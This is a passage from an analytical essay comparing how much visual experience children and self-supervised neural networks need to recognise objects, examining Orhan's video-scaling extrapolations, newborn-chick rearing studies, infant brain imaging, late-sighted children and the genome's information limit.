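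Both studies use ImageNet and take their human score from two people. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes the test. Each person saw a photograph beside a list of all 1,000 categories, with 13 example photographs per category, and picked five. Top-5 accuracy is the share of photographs for which the right category was among the five. One person practised on 500 photographs and then got 5.1% of 1,500 wrong. The other practised on 100 and got 12.0% of 258 wrong. Orhan took 90% as a plausible lower bound on human accuracy. To match the examples people were given, he fine-tuned his networks on 13 labelled photographs per category, or about 1% of ImageNet's labels.

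This is an odd target for a question about childhood, because the two people were trained adults who spent about a minute on each photograph, and several minutes on the hardest. Over a third of the first person's errors came from fine distinctions, such as between dog breeds, and about a quarter from not realising that the right category was on the list. A five-year-old would do far worse. A network that reached 90% after five years' worth of video would have matched an adult with many more years of experience, so a network that fell short could still have learned as much as a child.

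The test favours people in that the adults had already heard names for many of these things, while the networks had only the 13 examples. Some of the "errors" on ImageNet are also debatable. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) cites a check of 20,000 test photographs in which roughly a fifth had more than one valid label, though this matters less when five answers are allowed.

### A million years or a billion

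In 2021, Orhan combined 1,301 hours of video. About 500 hours came from SAYCam, about 640 from films, which he included because people watch them, and the rest from adults' head cameras. He trained networks on all of it and on random stretches of 130, 13 and 1.3 hours, with three runs for each amount.

He used two self-supervised methods. DINO treats each frame as a separate picture. Temporal classification cuts the whole collection into 16,279 episodes of just under five minutes each and trains a network to identify which episode a frame came from. To do that, the network has to detect what stays the same while the view changes.

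With all 1,301 hours, temporal classification scored 42.6% and DINO 43.7%. Fitting lines to the individual scores that Orhan lists gives a gain of 7.0 points per tenfold increase in video for temporal classification and 4.6 for DINO. The rest is short arithmetic. For temporal classification:

(90 − 42.7) / 7.0 ≈ 6.8 tenfold increases

1,301 hours × 10^6.8 ≈ 8 billion hours ≈ 0.9 million years

DINO needs almost ten orders of magnitude more video, or about 1.4 billion years' worth. Orhan's estimates assume 24 hours of video a day, but allowing for sleep makes little difference at this scale.

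He then repeated the test with twice as many labels, to make up for what the adults already knew.

| Labels used after training on video | Temporal classification | DINO |
|---|---|---|
| About 1% of ImageNet | 0.9 million years | 1.4 billion years |
| 2% of ImageNet | 6,400 years | 2.3 million years |
| All of ImageNet, training only a final layer | 3.9 years | 1,000 years |

Doubling the labels raised the scores at 1,301 hours by about 12 points and barely changed the slopes. By comparison, a tenfold increase in video adds only five to seven points. For reaching 90%, adding about 13,000 labelled photographs was equivalent to multiplying the video by about 140 for temporal classification, or by about 600 for DINO.

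The last row's estimate of 3.9 years, or about eight and a half years of waking life, contradicts Orhan's statement that the estimates exceed a human lifetime by orders of magnitude "even in the most optimistic scenarios". He reasonably set that row aside because the two adults didn't get 1.28 million labelled examples. But a child in a talkative family may hear hundreds of thousands of named examples a year, so 13,000 labels seems too few for a model of childhood, though the child's examples cover far fewer categories.

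### What a straight line can't tell you

The two methods performed almost equally well on the full collection, yet their estimates differ about 1,500-fold, mostly because their scores differed on the smallest amount of video. With only 1.3 hours, temporal classification averaged 20.7% and DINO 29.5%. Temporal classification's lower starting score gives it a steeper line and a more optimistic forecast, which is perverse if the aim is to measure data efficiency.

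These estimates depend heavily on the 1.3-hour runs. Without them, the same calculation gives about 16 million years for temporal classification instead of 0.9 million, and 11 billion for DINO instead of 1.4 billion.

Orhan gives 95% confidence intervals of 0.2 to 6.7 million years for the first method, and 30 million to 300 billion years for the second. Even these wide intervals assume that the straight line holds. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the line has to bend, and Orhan expects the gains to shrink as networks approach human accuracy. That would make the true figures larger. He also notes that the early part of the curve might be steeper than his line, which would make the figures smaller. Frank and colleagues avoided part of this problem in their word-learning study by fitting S-shaped curves, which level off.

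Using films for half of the video probably made the estimates too low, because films show far more places and people than one person's daily life does.

The method more or less fails for robustness. Orhan tested the same networks on 17 sets of distorted or altered pictures, such as sketches and silhouettes, with 16 everyday categories. The DINO networks' accuracy rose only from about 22% to 26% with a thousandfold increase in video. Extending that trend to the human level gives an answer of over a trillion years, which means only that more video was barely helping.

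In a poster on the study, *How much human-like visual experience do current SSL algorithms need*, Orhan asks whether current self-supervised methods could recognise objects as well as people if they had the same kind and amount of visual experience. He answers "No" and lists three ways to read the result. Small changes to existing methods might be enough, networks might need bodies and other senses, or they might need stronger built-in biases. In his next study, he favoured the first reading.

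### Growing the network along with the video

The 2021 study increased the amount of data, but its networks had only 25 million and 88 million adjustable weights and received images of only 224 by 224 pixels. Orhan (2023), in *Scaling may be all you need for achieving human-level object recognition capacity*, argued that this made for an unfair comparison. By his rough estimate, the visual parts of a human brain have 100 trillion connections, and a retina has about 6 million colour-sensitive cells. If a child has a far larger network and a far sharper picture, it makes little sense to restrict both in the machine and then attribute its poorer performance to its learning method.

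So he varied three things at once. The video now came to 4,971 hours, three quarters of it from Ego4D's adult camera wearers and a tenth from SAYCam. He used all of it and random stretches down to half an hour, which made 13 training sets. He trained six networks on each, with 22 million to 633 million weights and pictures of up to 476 by 476 pixels, for a total of 78 trained models. All of them learned by filling in hidden parts of single frames. To the scores he fitted this formula:

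accuracy = (αₙ log n + βₙ) × (α_d log d + β_d) × (αᵣ log r + βᵣ)

Here n is the hours of video, d is the number of weights, r is the number of pixels, and the α and β terms are constants fitted to the data. The three brackets are multiplied together, so each extra hour of video helps more when the network is bigger or the picture is sharper. In the 2021 method, a tenfold increase in video helped by the same amount however good the rest of the system was.

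| | Hours of video | Weights | Picture size | Top-5 accuracy, 1% of labels | Top-5 accuracy, 2% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model trained | 4,971 | 0.6 billion | 476 × 476 | 59.8% | 71.4% |
| Everything doubled (projected) | about 10,000 | 1.3 billion | 672 × 672 | 71.8% | 83.1% |
| Everything quadrupled (projected) | about 20,000 | 2.5 billion | 952 × 952 | 83.5% | 93.6% |

The last row is the best known. Each doubling of all three adds 10 to 12 points, whereas doubling only the video added about two points for temporal classification in 2021.

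The projection reaches human-level accuracy only in the last column. With 1% of the labels, the condition that copies the human test, projected accuracy reaches only 83.5%. The shortfall is not huge, since by the same formula, increasing all three by roughly another half would close the gap, at about 29,000 hours of video. But the abstract reports only the human-level result and does not specify which labels it requires.

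Orhan also converts 20,000 hours into "2.3 years", again counting 24 hours a day. At 4,000 waking hours a year it is five years, or nearly everything a child sees before starting school. The projected amount is still within what a person sees during childhood, but it is more than a toddler has seen.

His robustness projection fits less well within a childhood. It requires 25 times as much of everything, including about 124,000 hours of video. He gives this as 14.2 years, counting 24 hours a day, but it would be 31 years of waking life. Even then, the projected score is 70.6% with the extra labels, slightly under the human average of 72.3%, and only 45.0% without them.

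### How one researcher got both answers

Much of the gap between the 2021 and 2023 projections disappears under matching conditions. The 2023 projection is based on 2% of the labels, for which the comparable 2021 figures are 6,400 years and 2.3 million years, rather than a million and a billion. The 2021 figures are still larger by a factor of about 3,000 for one method and a million for the other.

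The rest of the difference comes mainly from the size of the network and the picture. When Orhan used only his smallest 2023 network, kept the pictures at 224 by 224 pixels and extended the line for video alone, he got 1 million to 100 million years, close to his old result. The hypothetical network that needs 20,000 hours has over 100 times as many weights as that small network and receives 18 times as many pixels. The two studies' estimates for small networks are therefore similar, but the studies differ on whether a small network is the right comparison for a child.

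This matters for the argument about data efficiency because the number of hours of video that current methods need depends on the size of the network, and a brain is very large. The networks in the 2021 result may simply have been too small to use the video they were trained on.

The 2023 projection is the better of the two, mostly because it extrapolates only four times beyond the video Orhan had, while the earlier estimates extrapolated by factors of millions or billions. But he tried only three picture sizes, two of them nearly the same, and used the larger two only with the largest network, so there is very little evidence for the effect of resolution. The formula also doesn't cap accuracy at 100%. Doubling everything once more would take the projected accuracy with 2% of the labels past that limit, so the formula must fail somewhere very near the point where Orhan reads off his answer.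 He tried two other formulas and reports broadly similar results, but all three were fitted to the same 78 models, none of which had come close to 90%.

### Have later training runs borne either out?

The 2021 lines soon proved too low as forecasts of what networks would achieve. With 2% of the labels, they predict roughly 60% accuracy from 4,971 hours. The largest network of 2023 reached 71.4%, and a year later *HVM-1* (Orhan, 2024) reached 77.3% from the same collection by training on short clips instead of single frames. Orhan suggested that human-level recognition might be "even easier" to reach than he had estimated in 2023.

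That may be right about the training method, but HVM-1 used no more video than before, so its results can't show what more hours would do. A rough test is to compare it with *Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective*, in which Orhan and others trained a network of the same size on video from a single SAYCam child. All scores here are for ImageNet with 2% of the labels.

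| Training video | Hours | Picture size | Trained on single frames | Trained on clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One SAYCam child | 194 | 224 × 224 | 57% | 69% |
| Combined collection | 4,971 | 224 × 224 | 66.5% | 70.7% |
| Combined collection | 4,971 | 448 × 448 | 71.0% | 77.3% |
| Short YouTube clips | 1,330 | 224 × 224 | — | 76.1% |

Using 26 times as much video added nearly ten points for networks trained on single frames, about what the 2021 slopes would suggest, but less than two for networks trained on clips. Sharper pictures did more, adding over six points with no extra video. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different training schedules, and two data points are too few to establish a curve. Still, if clip-trained networks gain this little from more hours, four more years of video would help them little, and most of the improvement needed to reach 90% would have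 to come from bigger networks and sharper pictures. The YouTube result is consistent with this, since about a quarter as many hours gave a better score at the same resolution, presumably because the clips are so varied.

In action recognition, by contrast, HVM-1 clearly beat the trend lines that the single-child study had extrapolated from results with 0.19 to 194 hours of video. Orhan thinks the greater variety of the new collection might explain this. Evidently, one ability can improve more than its trend line predicts while another, learned from the same footage, hardly improves.

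Smaller networks have stayed near the 2021 results. In *Temporal Slowness in Central Vision Drives Semantic Object Learning*, Schaumlöffel, Aubret and colleagues (2026) trained networks on Ego4D's 3,670 hours much as Yu and colleagues did with toddlers' recordings, except that software predicted the wearer's gaze in nearly all of the video. Top-5 accuracy with 1% of the labels "barely goes beyond 40%", compared with about 90% for people. They froze the network and trained only a final layer, whereas Orhan fine-tuned his, so the match with his 43% may be partly luck. Training on the video more than once added only about half a point. The more human-like view helped the convolutional network recognise particular objects from new angles and against new backgrounds (67.0% versus 59.0%), but barely changed the ImageNet scores.

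Robotics researchers have now collected as much video as the 2023 projection calls for, because first-person video shows how hands do things. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) trained on 100 to 50,000 hours of it, the upper figure being more than twelve years of waking life, and then tested robots on physical tasks. In unfamiliar scenes, success rose from 49.1% to 73.2%, increasing nearly linearly with the logarithm of the hours. The last tenfold increase, from 5,000 to 50,000 hours, added 10.8 percentage points, so the gains showed no sign of slowing. *Motus2* (2026) found a similar relationship between 2,000 and 20,000 hours for errors in predicting how people's hands and wrists move.

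These results make log-linear extrapolation seem more plausible over a few tenfold increases. The 2023 study's extrapolation falls within that range, but the 2021 study's went far beyond it. In the familiar settings of *Open-HumanWAM*, however, success stayed between 87.4% and 89.0% regardless of how much video the model received. Orhan's target of 90% is in the range where such a curve has already flattened.

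None of this work tests object recognition. *HumanNet* (2026) also evaluates its million hours of first- and third-person video of people by how well robots learn from it. Aw and colleagues found that their World Model kept most of its ability when trained on 868 hours of children's video instead of about 7,000 hours of more varied footage, but they measured motion, depth and outlines, not ImageNet categories. To check the 2023 projection, someone would have to train a network of about 2.5 billion weights on 20,000 hours of high-resolution video, fine-tune it on the 13 photographs per category that the two adults had, and publish the score. Nobody seems to have done this yet.

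## Newborns, restricted vision and what evolution supplies

Extrapolating from video treats a child like an untrained network, whose abilities all come from its input. Researchers can test what a learner starts with by restricting what it sees from birth. They can't raise a baby in an empty room, but they have raised chicks, which can walk on the day they hatch and need no parent, in nearly empty surroundings.

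### Chicks that saw one object

Justin Wood published the basic experiment in 2013, and *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes it in detail. Thirty-five chicks hatched in darkness. Each then lived alone in a white plastic chamber, 66 by 42 centimetres, with screens on two of its walls. For a week, the only object a chick saw was a virtual one about 8 centimetres long, which turned back and forth through 60 degrees every six seconds.

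Chicks imprint, becoming attached to something they see early in life and staying near it. In the second week, Wood used this attachment to test whether the chicks recognized the object. Once an hour, for 20 minutes, one screen showed the familiar object and the other showed an unfamiliar one. A trial counted as correct if the chick spent more of that time near the familiar object. That object appeared either from angles the chick had already seen or from one of 11 new ranges of angles. Some of the new angles changed the image more than swapping one object for the other would have.

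In *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Lee, Gujarathi and Wood, 2021), the chicks were right 79% of the time with the familiar view and 69% with new ones, compared with 50% for guessing. These scores may understate what the chicks could recognise, because a chick can recognise its own object and still go to inspect the unfamiliar one.

Wood concluded at the time that newborn brains already have mechanisms for recognising objects from any angle. On that view, the chicks could hardly have learned so much from a week with one object.

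### Networks in the same chamber

Lee and colleagues tested that intuition by building a copy of the chamber in a video game engine. A virtual chick wandered inside it while a camera on its head recorded images of 64 by 64 pixels. They then trained networks without labels on 10,000 of these images, all showing one object from one range of angles. To test a network, they froze it and trained a simple classifier on top to tell the two objects apart. The best methods did about as well as the chicks, even when the classifier had labelled examples from only one range of angles.

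Pandey and colleagues tested many more networks in a 2024 follow-up. Five self-supervised methods scored between 68.5% and 82.6% on new angles, with a classifier trained on the other 11 ranges of angles. The researchers also varied the number of layers and tested the same networks before any training.

| Network | Untrained | Trained in the chamber |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, learning from neighbouring video frames | 52.5% | 77.2% |
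| 10 layers, SimCLR | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| 34 layers, SimCLR | 76.1% | 80.3% |

All three are convolutional networks, so they have a useful spatial bias built in. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2023) tested transformers, which lack that bias and have to learn how the parts of an image relate. Most of the transformers matched or beat the chicks after training on 80,000 images, and larger transformers needed no more images than smaller ones. A convolutional network that learned in the same way scored 7.3% higher than the main transformer, so the built-in bias helped but wasn't necessary.

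Both papers on transformers and the earlier paper conclude that networks don't need more data than newborn animals. Whether the numbers support this depends on whether repeated presentations of the same image are counted. Pandey and colleagues assume that a brain learns from ten images a second and that a chick sleeps half the time, which gives the chick about 3 million images in its first week. The largest training set had 80,000 images, or about 2.2 waking hours at that rate. But the networks went through it 100 times, for 8 million presentations, nearly three times the chick's total. The ten-layer SimCLR network stopped improving at around 20,000 images, or 2 million presentations, which is fewer than the chick's total by either count.

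The rate of ten images a second is a guess based on brain rhythms, and Pandey and colleagues say the field has no established way to match image counts between animals and machines. The chicks also had a week before their first test, so the experiment can't show how little time they needed.

### How much the chick test can show

An obvious objection is that telling two objects apart in a white room is easy. The table supports this objection, because a 34-layer network with random weights scored 76.1%. A suitable network design could therefore achieve most of the accuracy without any training.

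In the 2024 paper, Pandey and colleagues also trained the same kinds of network on video from adults' head cameras, filmed in ordinary surroundings, and tested them on the chicks' two objects. Neither object appeared in that video, yet these networks generally did about as well as those trained on views from the chamber. The researchers take this as a sign of how much a network can learn from a bare room. It could equally mean that the classifier, which was trained on labelled pictures of both objects, accounted for much of the performance, and that nearly any reasonable set of visual features would have been enough.

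Because the chicks had no labels, Pandey and colleagues trained networks to redraw images of a single object, then measured how badly the networks redrew the test images. The convolutional network and three of the four transformers made larger errors on the unfamiliar object than on the familiar one. This test is fairer, but it gives a difference in average error, which can't be compared directly with the chicks' 69%.

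Researchers also helped the networks by controlling what they saw. Lee and colleagues deleted images with no object in them, and in the later study the virtual chick kept its gaze on the object as it crossed the chamber. A real chick has to look at the object and follow it without such help, which it does because of tendencies it hatched with.

Wood and his co-authors now say the original conclusion needs revising. Since networks can learn the task from what can be seen in the chamber, they see no need to assume that chicks hatch with object recognition. Instead, they propose an inborn "generic temporal learning machinery" that learns from how images follow one another.

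Networks may learn something without chicks learning it too. Pandey and colleagues cite earlier chick experiments that provide better evidence. When an object moved too fast, the chicks' memory of it was distorted in the direction of movement, and when it moved jerkily, they failed simple tests of colour and shape. So what a chick sees affects what it can recognise. The same results suggest that chicks hatch prepared for a world in which things move slowly and smoothly.

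### Object categories at two months

Human babies can't walk over to a screen, and for the first months their looking behaviour gives little sign of what they can tell apart. In *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex*, O’Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (February 2026) instead measured brain activity with functional MRI, which tracks blood flow. They scanned 130 awake two-month-olds in Dublin and kept data from 101 after discarding recordings with too much movement. They also analysed data from 44 nine-month-olds and 17 adults.

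The babies saw three pictures from each of 12 categories, including cats, birds, trees, food and shopping trolleys. The pictures grew larger on the screen to hold the babies' attention. The researchers calculated how similar the patterns of brain activity were for every pair of pictures. A part of the brain separates the categories if two different cats produce more similar patterns there than a cat and a towel do.

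At two months, the ventral visual cortex, which is central to recognising things in adults, already grouped objects in this way. The grouping remained after O'Doherty and colleagues allowed for the objects' size, colour, elongation and compactness. The separation of animals from other things was also present, but much weaker than later. Its correlation with the brain patterns was 0.20 at two months, 0.55 at nine months and 0.66 in adults. A region on the side of the brain that is also involved in recognising objects showed no reliable pattern at two months.

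The researchers then gave the same pictures to untrained and fully trained versions of AlexNet, an early deep network. In early visual cortex, babies' activity resembled the untrained network's more than adults' did. But at every age, the trained network was a better match than the untrained one, whether it had trained with or without labels. A brain with very little experience therefore already has, in some form, features that a machine learns from a large collection of photographs.

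How little can be estimated. The babies' average age was 2.4 months, or about 73 days, counted from the due date. The sleep equation from Galland and colleagues implies about ten waking hours a day at that age:

73 days × 10.1 waking hours ≈ 740 hours

A baby of exactly two months would have had about 610 hours. Even at 1.8 fixations a second, the rate measured in five-month-olds, 740 hours contain fewer than 5 million fixations, about 4% of the number of image presentations in a typical ImageNet training run. Most of those fixations would be blurred views of a few people and rooms.

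Babies may have learned the categories in 740 hours, so this result doesn't prove that the categories are inborn. The World Model, the network that learned about motion and depth from children's recordings, made most of its progress on depth in 44 hours of video. O'Doherty and colleagues leave open whether babies learn the categories in two months or are born able to distinguish them.

One of the picture categories was crabs, which few two-month-olds can have seen many of. If an infant's brain responds to two crabs with similar patterns, it is probably responding to general features of shape and texture, whatever their origin, rather than to knowledge of crabs. The results for rubber ducks fit this reading, since the brain patterns for them grouped with those for animals at every age, including adulthood.

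The signals were also faint. The researchers could see the categories only by averaging over many pairs of babies, so the study gives little evidence about what any one baby can distinguish. Separate patterns in the brain also don't mean that a baby can use them, and babies' looking behaviour doesn't show the distinction between animals and objects until about ten months.

### Children who gain sight late

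Some children are born with cataracts so dense that they see little more than light and dark. In rich countries surgeons usually remove them within months, but elsewhere a child may wait for years. Project Prakash finds and treats such children in India and studies how they learn to see. By 2013 it had screened over 40,000 children and operated on more than 400, according to *Restoring Vision through “Project Prakash”*.

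These children do not recognise things as soon as the bandages come off, but they also do not start like newborns and catch up. This suggests that recognition is neither entirely inborn nor entirely dependent on experience.

Some abilities appear almost immediately. *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* reports that sensitivity to colour reaches normal levels within days. *Testing geometry and 3D perception in children following vision restoring cataract-removal surgery* describes earlier work in which some visual illusions fooled children immediately after surgery. The children took days to learn to match an object by sight to one they had only touched.

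*Learning to see after early and extended blindness* (May, Arach and colleagues, 2022) is the best overview of longer-term outcomes. It reviews 42 studies of people whose blindness began in their first year and lasted at least two years. The review found a fairly consistent split when it counted only comparisons with sighted people made at least six months after treatment.

| Usually in the normal range | Usually impaired |
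|---|---|
| Colour | Sharpness and contrast |
| Simple flat shapes | Three-dimensional and partly hidden shapes |
| Telling a face from something else | Telling one face from another (less certain) |
| Recognising human movement from moving dots | Detecting the overall direction of many moving dots |

The split is clearest in shape recognition. In *The Limits of Shape Recognition following Late Emergence from Blindness*, McKyton, Ben-Zion and colleagues report that late-sighted children can recognise shapes they can trace from an edge of colour or brightness, but struggle when recognition requires an assumption, such as that light comes from above or that one object is hiding part of another. Most everyday recognition requires such assumptions because objects are often shaded, tilted and partly hidden, like a cup on a crowded table.

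Late-sighted patients also have trouble grouping visual elements by brightness, colour or form. Several months after surgery, the patients tested by Vogelsang, Ganesh and Sinha (2025) still did poorly on grouping tests designed for infants. *Expert-level understanding of social scenes requires early visual experience* (Naveh, Attias and colleagues, 2025) reports lasting trouble with body language and social scenes. But some complex skills do come with practice. The children in *Learning to perceive shape from temporal integration following late emergence from blindness* (Orlov, Raveh and colleagues, 2021) learned to recognise objects moving behind a narrow slit, which means piecing together a shape that is never visible all at once.

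These results don't establish that the left column is due to evolution and the right one to experience. Dense cataracts let some light through, which may be enough to maintain colour vision and a rough sense of size. Six months after surgery, a child has also had about 2,000 waking hours of sight in which to learn simple shapes.

The impairments are no easier to interpret. A brain deprived of sight for years differs from a newborn's because it has kept developing, partly around touch and hearing. Vision also remains poor after treatment. Among the 149 people for whom May and colleagues had full data, a treated person with average vision needed letters about eleven times larger than a person with normal sight does. Poor results may therefore reflect a missed period of development or weak eyes, not just too little data. Most of the studies were tiny, with a median of four participants.

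*Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* offers another explanation: the first images late-sighted children see are too sharp and colourful. Their eyes have matured behind the cataracts, so they skip much of the blurry, colourless stage of infancy. Networks trained on a simulated version of that stage learned to rely on overall shape. If children do too, missing the stage could harm their face recognition. The blurry start would then be part of what evolution supplies, although it contains no knowledge of objects.

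### Short periods of blindness

People whose cataracts were removed in infancy are a cleaner test, because they missed only the first weeks or months of vision. For *Impact of a transient neonatal visual deprivation*, Mattioni, Rezk and colleagues scanned 14 adults who had been blind for the first 3 to 143 days of life. Their early visual cortex still represented fine visual detail less well than that of other adults. But faces, bodies, houses, tools and words produced patterns as distinct as in other adults in the later visual region where O'Doherty and colleagues found categories in babies.

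So the first months of sight aren't necessary for categories to form. This doesn't make the categories inborn, since these adults had been seeing for decades, and written words can hardly be an inherited category. Mattioni and colleagues also trained a network on images degraded to resemble the adults' vision. Its early layers separated the categories poorly, but its later layers did so as well as those of a network trained on clear images. A network trained on clear images and tested on degraded ones never did as well. A learner can thus form good categories from poor input if it has had time to adapt to it.

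Longer blindness seems to impair the processing of faces more than that of places. In *Visual and auditory object representations in ventral visual cortex after restoring sight*, Rączy, Linke and colleagues (2025) found that people treated for congenital cataracts had a markedly weaker face-specific brain response than sighted people, but the same response to scenes. Evidently, some visual abilities depend more on early experience than others.

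### What a genome can hold

Some researchers describe evolution as training that took place before birth. On this view, a newborn resembles a pretrained network, and childhood is more like fine-tuning. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador explained in 2019 that this comparison is limited because anything evolution supplies has to pass through the genome, which is small.

The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each of which carries at most two bits, so it holds about 750 megabytes. The visual parts of the brain have very roughly 100 trillion connections, and naming the target of each one among 100 billion nerve cells takes about 37 bits:

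10^14 connections × 37 bits ≈ 3.7 × 10^15 bits

Specifying every connection in the human brain would take about 600,000 times as much information as the genome can hold, even if the genome encoded nothing else. Zador concluded that genes must instead encode rules for wiring a brain. He still thought that much animal behaviour is innate, and that the genome's limited capacity favours rules that work in many situations.

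A short rule can achieve a lot in a convolutional network. A filter of nine numbers, applied at every position of a 224 by 224 image, sets about 450,000 connections. The untrained 34-layer network in the chick study got its 76.1% from rules like this, with no information in its weights.

The limit is also weaker than it looks, because an ability can be stored in other ways than as a list of connections. The smaller of the networks Orhan trained in 2021 has 25 million weights. At four bytes each, they take up 100 megabytes, which would fit into the genome seven times over. Zador's arithmetic rules out inheriting a complete wiring diagram, but not inheriting as much visual knowledge as a decent image recogniser has. That is still unlikely, because nobody knows of a way for genes to set millions of individual connections, and the genome has much else to specify.

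Those who think learning explains more can cite the transformers in the chick chamber and the generic networks trained on video from children's head cameras, all of which started without knowledge of objects. But researchers chose the training tasks, decided how to alter the images and often reused settings that had worked before. In the chick study, the main transformer learned by matching frames up to a fraction of a second apart, a window the researchers picked to resemble the timing of real nerve cells. That choice gave the model a small piece of inherited structure, based on what people already knew about how brains see.

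### Sutskever's five-year-old

The best-known recent version of the evolution argument comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Sutskever recalled being excited about cars at five, and said he was fairly sure that he could already recognise them well enough to drive. Yet a five-year-old doesn't "get to see that much data", he said, and the data has very little variety because the child spends most of the time at home.

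Sutskever added after the story about cars that this ability might also come from evolution. He had just said there was a strong case that evolution has given people a lot for vision, hearing and movement. His evidence for better learning came instead from language, mathematics and programming. He argued that if people learn well in a field that did not exist until recently, evolution can't have prepared them for it, so they may simply have a better learning method.

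His description of the data is partly right. Head-camera recordings do show few different objects, but a five-year-old has had a lot of data when it is measured in hours or fixations. A child who loves cars also sees more of them than most children do, including toy cars and cars in picture books. The claim about driving is based on a childhood memory, and recognising cars is a small part of driving.

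The test he proposes, whether a skill is older than the species' recent history, doesn't cleanly separate what people inherit from what they learn. Cars, like programming, are too new for anyone to have inherited a concept of them, so a child has to learn what they look like. But the child does so with a visual system that evolved to pick out solid, moving things, which presumably makes cars easy to learn. The same could be true of reading, which is new but relies on an old ability to recognise shapes. People who do well in a new field therefore didn't inherit the finished skill, but they may have had inherited help in learning it.

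### Counting inheritance as data

If one still adds evolution's contribution to the child's data, the total depends almost entirely on what one counts.

| What to count | Amount | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| The genome, at two bits a letter | 750 megabytes | Most of it doesn't specify vision |
| One bit of selection in each of 500 million generations | About 60 megabytes | Mixing genes through sex could raise the rate |
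| Waking hours of one line of ancestors over 500 million years | 2 trillion hours | Almost none of what they saw reached their offspring |

These counts are rough. The second assumes that selection halves the candidates in each generation, and the third assumes that every ancestor was awake for 4,000 hours a year. By the first two counts, evolution adds less data than a small collection of photographs. By the third, it adds two million times as much video as V-JEPA 2's entire collection. The third count is the hardest to defend, though it is the one people usually have in mind when they call evolution a vast training run. An ancestor's lifetime of seeing affected the genome only through how many offspring it had, whereas a network's weights change with every batch of images.

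A more sensible unit would be the amount of training that inherited structure saves, measured by how many images a learner without it would need to reach the same ability. The chick study shows why this doesn't give a fixed number either. Before training, the 34-layer network was 16 percentage points ahead of the ten-layer one, entirely because of its design. After training in the chamber, it was almost 9 points behind. The value of inherited structure depends on the task, the learning method and how much data follows, and nobody knows the equivalent figures for a baby.

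Before birth, while the eyes are still closed, waves of spontaneous activity sweep across the retina. Pandey and colleagues suggest that these waves may train the visual system before it has seen anything. Because the genome produces the waves but the brain learns from them, they could count as inheritance, data or both.

A fair comparison would then also have to include decades of failed network designs and the experiments behind each setting. Few of those were published, so that total can't be counted either.

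Leaving inheritance out is reasonable for some purposes. A company that wants a robot to learn from a few hundred hours of video, for example, cares how much input a child needs after birth. But the company can't conclude from the child's low total that a better learning rule exists. The child may need less data partly because it inherits a starting point that a learning rule alone wouldn't reproduce.
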